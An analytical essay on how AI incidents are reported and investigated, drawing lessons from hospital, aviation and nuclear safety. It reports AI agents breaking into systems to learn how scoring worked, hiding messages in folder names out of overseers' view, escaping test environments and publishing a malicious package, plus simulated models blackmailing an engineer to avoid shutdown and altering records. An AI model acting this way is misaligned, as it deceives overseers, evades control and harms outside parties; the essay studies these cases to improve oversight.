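A spokesperson for California's Office of Emergency Services defended the state's narrow list, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Opponents of a broader reporting duty usually cite cost, trivial reports and leaks.

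A company with more than $500 million in revenue can easily afford to fill in a form. Keeping the evidence costs more because model weights and full logs take up a lot of storage. Logs also contain users' private data, which other laws may require the company to delete. But Anthropic was able to discover in August that it had a break-in in January only because it had kept the transcripts. A reasonable compromise would be to keep full records of tests, which contain little private data, and to keep records from real users for a shorter time. Cost is a much stronger objection for small companies, and Matias and Zhang suggest public infrastructure to make reporting cheaper for them.

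Trivial reports are a more serious problem, and fines can make it worse. Suppose a report takes $5,000 of staff time, the fine for missing a reportable incident is $1 million, and the state has a 20% chance of finding out. The company saves money by reporting any event that has more than a 2.5% chance of being reportable, since

0.025 × 0.2 × $1,000,000 = $5,000

Most of the events it reports might then turn out not to qualify.

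The same fine may be too small to bring in the reports that matter most. In the earlier example, filing a report cost a company $1.5 million on average because of the risk of a lawsuit. That is more than California's maximum fine, so even a company certain to be caught would save money by staying silent. A regulator could therefore receive hundreds of harmless reports and miss the damaging ones. A higher fine would encourage companies to report the damaging cases but would also bring in more trivial ones, so fines need to be combined with protection for candid reports.

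The number of reports a broad duty would produce depends on which events must be reported. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of a security company estimates that AI agents took unauthorised actions in more than 80 known cases during training or testing, and that about half of these affected an outside party. One analyst could read 80 reports in a year, spending two days on each. But if a company ran a million agent sessions a day and had to report the one in 10,000 that crossed some limit, it would file 100 reports a day. Spending an hour on each would take about 20 full-time staff.

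Regulators could ask for a full report on the first event of each kind and a monthly count of the rest. They would have to decide what counts as one event. For example, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found the message board, which regulators could count as one near miss or as 1,200.

The last objection is that a good report could do harm if the wrong people read it. An account of how an agent escaped its test environment might help somebody else's agent escape, or reveal to competitors how the developer trains its models. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public records laws, but both can share them with other government bodies. California also limits the risk by asking only for a "short and plain statement" of what happened, but that gives other developers little to learn from.

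Regulators could require the company to send a brief notice within 72 hours and later let investigators read the full logs on its premises, so that no copy leaves the building. The state could then publish a description of the failure that is general enough to protect the company but specific enough for other companies to search their own records, as Anthropic did after OpenAI's disclosure in July.

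## Do reports lead to better oversight?

A failure report improves oversight only if someone follows it up. Somebody has to reconstruct the event, find its causes, change something, test the change and tell others who run similar systems. Many organisations put most of their effort into collecting reports and have little left for this work.

### From a report to a tested change

Suppose the second nurse on the children's ward did report the syringe that looked too full. An investigator would first reconstruct the event by checking the order log, the child's earlier records and the scale. Logs are better evidence than memories because people remember an event differently once they know how it ended.

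To find causes, the investigator considers, for each step, whether the near miss would have happened without it. It would not have happened if the scale had no unit button, or if the software had compared the child's weight with her age. It might not have happened on a quieter shift. Hospitals call this root cause analysis, a practice they took from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Peerally, Carr and colleagues (2016), in *The problem with root cause analysis*, object even to the name, because it suggests that every event has a single root cause.

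The hospital then has to choose a fix. The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large hospital network, rates fixes as stronger the less they depend on people remembering something. Locking the scale to kilograms is a strong fix because it makes the mistake nearly impossible. A checklist is a medium fix, and retraining the nurses or sending a reminder is a weak one.

Testing the lock takes a minute, but someone should check again in six months, in case the ward has bought a new scale. A software warning about implausible weights needs a longer trial, since doctors will ignore it if it goes off for every heavy child. The hospital should also tell the scale's manufacturer and other hospitals that use the software.

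### Hospitals that collect more than they change

By the mid-2010s, Britain's national reporting system was receiving about 1.5 million reports of patient safety incidents a year. About a fifth concerned falls, which hospitals could have counted in other ways. Carl Macrae, a safety researcher who had also studied airlines, argued in 2016 that healthcare had copied aviation's reporting systems without its investigators. He considered repeated reports of one type of event a sign that staff were good at reporting but the organisation was bad at learning.

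Investigating 1.5 million reports at three working days each would occupy more than 20,000 full-time investigators, so nobody could investigate them all. Macrae wanted short reports that served only to trigger an investigation, with criteria that directed staff towards current dangers and a catch-all category for anything else. He also wanted an independent safety team to receive the reports, because a line manager may filter bad news or use it to discipline people.

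Other researchers see more value in the reports. A group that had analysed over 50,000 written reports from primary care replied in *Opportunities for incident reporting* that people could learn from them, but agreed that simply collecting more would not be enough. *Learning from incidents in healthcare* (2016) proposes concentrating on learning by local healthcare providers, because both local and national systems are overwhelmed. These proposals can work together, since a large collection can reveal that many wards have the same trouble with weights, and the staff of one ward can explain why.

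Overall results have been modest. Sehgal describes the impact of reporting systems in healthcare as mixed and lists a lack of sustainable change among the barriers. One likely reason is that hospitals often choose weak fixes. Hibbert and colleagues (2018) graded 1,137 recommendations from 227 investigations of serious events in the Australian state of Victoria. They rated 8% strong, 44% medium and 48% weak, and 72% of the investigations produced no strong recommendation. At one American teaching hospital, Kellogg and colleagues (2017) reviewed 302 root cause analyses done over eight years. Training was the most common solution, and the same types of event kept happening.

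Both studies graded proposed fixes, not their effects on patients, and sometimes staff do need training. But a safety office can order a training course itself, while changing a scale or software requires money and someone else's cooperation, which probably explains much of the preference for weak fixes.

The same ranking of fixes applies to AI. After the July break-ins, Anthropic acknowledged that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now expects outside testers to cut off internet access by default and verify this before each evaluation, which is a strong fix if the block works. The classifier that blocks escape attempts is weaker because it has to recognise the attempt first. Instructing the model not to use the internet is weaker still, although it takes almost no effort.

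### How much of aviation's safety record comes from reporting?

Individual successes are easier to document than an overall effect. In 1998 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, described ten deaths from potassium chloride. Eight followed direct infusion of the concentrated drug, in most cases because staff had mistaken it for another medicine with similar packaging. The commission advised hospitals to remove the concentrate from wards. A hospital with one such death might have blamed the nurse, but the collected cases pointed to the packaging and storage.

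Aviation has the strongest claim to have learned from reports on a large scale. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024) calculated the risk of death for airline passengers worldwide:

| Period | Boardings for each passenger killed |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

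Flying became about 39 times safer, but the table does not show how much of the improvement came from reporting. The risk roughly halved from each of the first three decades to the next. Countries and airlines adopted reporting systems gradually, so a sudden drop in risk would not be expected, and there was none. The largest improvement, nearly threefold, came while company reporting programmes were spreading in the United States, but airlines were also installing better warning systems and replacing old aircraft at the time.

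Weeks after TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in 1974, the FAA required large airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. Such crashes then became much rarer, clearly in large part because of this technology. The device protects a crew whether or not anyone has reported a confusing chart. But the accident helped bring about the requirement, so feedback and technology were not really separate causes.

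Comparing airlines with one another over time gives a better idea of what they learn. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) compared US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that they became safer after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near misses with obvious danger, but not after near misses that lacked a clear warning of serious danger. This is discouraging because unanticipated failures often look harmless at first.

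Even a major accident does not guarantee a prompt, strong fix. When a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, investigators soon suspected software that could push the nose down because of a single faulty sensor. The FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for dealing with it, and Boeing began changing the software. In December, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. Airlines kept flying the aircraft, relying on the instructions, and in March 2019 a second one crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people.

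### Can organisations learn their way out of accidents?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however hard people try to learn from earlier ones. The parts of these systems interact in ways nobody planned and operators cannot quickly understand. The systems are also tightly coupled, meaning that one event leads to the next with little time or slack to intervene. Three Mile Island was his leading example. Each accident in such a system comes from a new combination of small failures, so fixing the causes of one accident does little to prevent the next. A new safety device can make things worse, because it is one more part that can interact with the others.

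Todd La Porte and colleagues at Berkeley studied organisations that seemed to be exceptions, including US aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe drew on this research in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001), which describes how staff in such organisations treat a small failure as a possible sign of trouble in the whole system, distrust simple explanations, and in an emergency defer to whoever knows most, regardless of rank. On a carrier, even a junior sailor who sees a hazard on the deck can stop a landing.

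The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the records of US nuclear weapons for *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a long series of near misses, even though the case should have favored the high-reliability theory. The military had money, discipline and an overwhelming reason to avoid accidents, and no weapon had ever detonated by accident.

One near-accident happened during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962. A guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence. He shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which was connected to other bases. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and crews ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons and prepared to take off, believing that war had begun. An officer stopped them on the runway. The alarm network, a safety measure, had created the danger through the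 kind of unplanned interaction that Perrow had described.

Sagan also found that commanders had reasons to play down near misses and that secrecy kept lessons from spreading. He concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better. La Porte objected that Sagan had misrepresented his group. He said it had studied how some organisations achieve unusual reliability and had never claimed that good organisation could prevent every accident.

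The safety record alone cannot settle the argument. If accidental detonations happened at random once a century on average, there would be a 67% chance (e^−0.4) of having none in 40 years. With 95% confidence, 40 years without one rules out only rates above about one every 13 years. Perrow's theory is also hard to disprove, since its supporters can always reply that the accident has not happened yet.

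There is good evidence that people and organisations learn something from past attempts. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013) combined 46 samples of individuals and teams and found that discussing a task afterwards improved performance by roughly a quarter. Madsen and Desai (2010) found that organisations launching rockets learned more from failed launches than from successful ones. Unlike nuclear commanders, though, these organisations had failures that were hard to overlook, and the next launch soon tested the repair.

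In practice, the two theories differ on whether designers should add vigilance or remove connections. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated, but they fetched software packages from one shared store. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) explains that the store did not keep users' activity separate, so agents could see traces of one another and leave messages in folder names. Giving each agent its own store would have cut the connection, as Perrow's theory recommends. A high-reliability theorist would want someone to treat the first strange folder name as a warning about the whole test. Separate stores do not rely on anyone noticing a problem, but they cost more and slow the agents down if each has to download everything itself.

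### Fixes that fit only the reported case

When an AI model behaves badly, developers can try to fix the behaviour by training the model on examples. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) measured whether such fixes also work in situations unlike the one that prompted them. Earlier research had found that in invented scenarios, AI models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training, then tested it on scenarios that offered a chance to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Amounts of text are given in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

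| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

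The last two methods did equally well on these tests, but the model trained on giving advice did best overall in a broader automated audit. Training on scenarios like the tests improved the test score without reducing misbehaviour on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included such scenarios, almost never committed blackmail in the tests, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

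Kutasov and colleagues think the advice worked better because it taught reasons as well as actions. When they skipped the step where Claude rewrote its advice to fit Anthropic's written principles, misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%. In another experiment, documents about those principles and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

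Training on cases like the test also makes the test less useful for detecting the wider problem. A low score was evidence that the model behaved well in general, but after the training it may show only that the model has learned to handle that type of scenario.

The experiments used older models and simulated situations, so they do not establish that the broader training prevents real incidents. In later simulations, Anthropic found other kinds of misbehaviour, including altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. It is also uncertain how long such improvements last. Kutasov and colleagues found that the improvements in their study survived further reinforcement learning. In a separate project where AI agents developed the fixes, Anthropic did not test whether the gains would survive extensive training on other tasks.

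Software that blocks bad actions can also fit the reported cases too closely. The blocks that Anthropic introduced in October 2026 stopped every case it had reported. Engineers should always test a fix against the reported cases, since it can miss the problem that prompted it, as the indicator light at Three Mile Island did. But passing this test does not show how many new failures the blocks would miss or how often they would stop legitimate work.

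Anthropic could get better evidence by hiding some cases from the designers until the blocks are finished. If the blocks miss a share *m* of similar failures, the chance that they stop all of *k* hidden cases is

(1 − m)^k

Catching all 20 of 20 hidden cases would rule out a miss rate above about 14% with 95% confidence. With 10 cases, the limit would be 26%. These limits apply only to failures like the hidden ones, so a separate team should also invent cases that differ from anything on record.

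In addition to the blocks, Anthropic will keep internal evaluations off the live internet until it confirms that its security and monitoring reliably catch such behaviour, Search Engine Journal reports. According to the Tribune, Anthropic is also extending its alignment training, which had focused on coding, to web search and computer use.

Re-creating an incident to test a newer model has a different weakness, because the model may recognise the simulation. In September, Anthropic put Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in a simulation of the exercise in which Mythos 5 had published a malicious package. Both took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5 had, but still at rates the company found concerning. Whenever they did so, they had first stated that their surroundings were simulated. This time that was true, so their behaviour is uncertain evidence of what they would do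 on the real internet.

### Who investigates?

The company that had the failure usually has the best evidence about it, but also the most to lose from a damaging explanation. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety non-profits, spend six days at its offices between 29 July and 16 August.

Based on OpenAI's early account, The Decoder reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues later concluded that the agents were instead mainly trying to find out how the automatic scoring worked. Better protection for the answers would therefore not have removed the main reason for the attack.

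More time and data made a large difference. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and at first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. This selection could easily make the attack look more central to the agents' activity than it was. The investigators did not receive another 1,196 transcripts until the third visit. These included some duplicates and were chosen because the agents had used the main message board. The investigators then learned that "PHASEONE", which they had thought was a stage in one of the agents' projects, was the name of an agent that had assigned work to many of the others.

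To check whether the larger set was complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. They estimated that the set covered the agents behind well over 95% of activity on the board. The check was good, but it could not detect agents that had communicated only outside the board.

The agreement with OpenAI covered seven questions, mostly about what the agents had done and why. It excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned fixes were adequate. The outsiders could therefore reconstruct the event and identify some causes, but they could not test the fixes.

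The investigators also depended on an OpenAI model to read the evidence. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so they used about $400,000 of free credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. It missed a large amount of data for one draft chart, reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. The investigators did not catch it lying but doubted that they would have noticed if it had. Comparing its findings with those of another company's model might have exposed some of its mistakes.

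OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms. In return, the investigators could state at the top whether the company had removed anything important without an agreed explanation. They stated that it had not, except where the report noted it. These terms were better than those of an evaluation two months earlier, when, as METR (2026) disclosed, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the whole post. But Wijk and colleagues admitted that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had influenced some decisions about the text. Forlini (2026) noted that some information remained undisclosed even after OpenAI and the investigators had published their reports.

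The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can enter an accident site without an invitation, examine wreckage and records, and subpoena evidence. It chooses its own questions and publishes its findings without the airline's approval. People suing for damages cannot use its reports in court, which makes it easier for companies to cooperate. The board cannot order changes, but the Department of Transportation must respond to its recommendations within 90 days.

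Even the NTSB relies on the companies involved for expertise. Manufacturers and airlines may join an investigation as parties, and in a 1999 study RAND warned that the prospect of lawsuits gave them a conflict of interest. NTSB investigations are also slow. A final report usually takes one to two years, by which time an AI developer may have replaced the model several times. The board partly addresses this by publishing preliminary facts after about 30 days, which AI investigators could also do.

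In autumn 2026, AI companies began to give outside evaluators access before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Embedded evaluators, autumn 2026 | NTSB |
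|---|---|---|---|
| Source of access | Invitation after the incident | Continuing agreement with the company | Law |
| Scope | Seven agreed questions | Agreed for each evaluator at OpenAI; broad access for METR at Anthropic | The board decides |
| Evidence | Data that OpenAI supplied | Similar to an employee's for METR at Anthropic; within the agreed scope at OpenAI | Site access and subpoenas |
| Company's control over publication | Could redact non-public information | No veto at Anthropic, but narrow redactions; OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays | No approval needed |

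An evaluator who is already inside a company can follow a problem as soon as someone notices it. Someone with broad access at OpenAI in May might have heard about the agents' message board and asked who was dealing with it. They would also know which records exist, so they would depend less on the company's choice of transcripts.

Evaluators who work with a company for a long time can become too deferential to it. Anthropic compares its METR evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to review its supervision, and his 2009 report found that the examiners had deferred too much to the banks. Those examiners had legal powers, whereas an AI evaluator's access depends on an agreement with the company. Rotating the evaluators would help, as would having a second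 group check a sample of their conclusions. OpenAI could also let its embedded evaluators test whether its repairs since July have worked, which it excluded from the first investigation.
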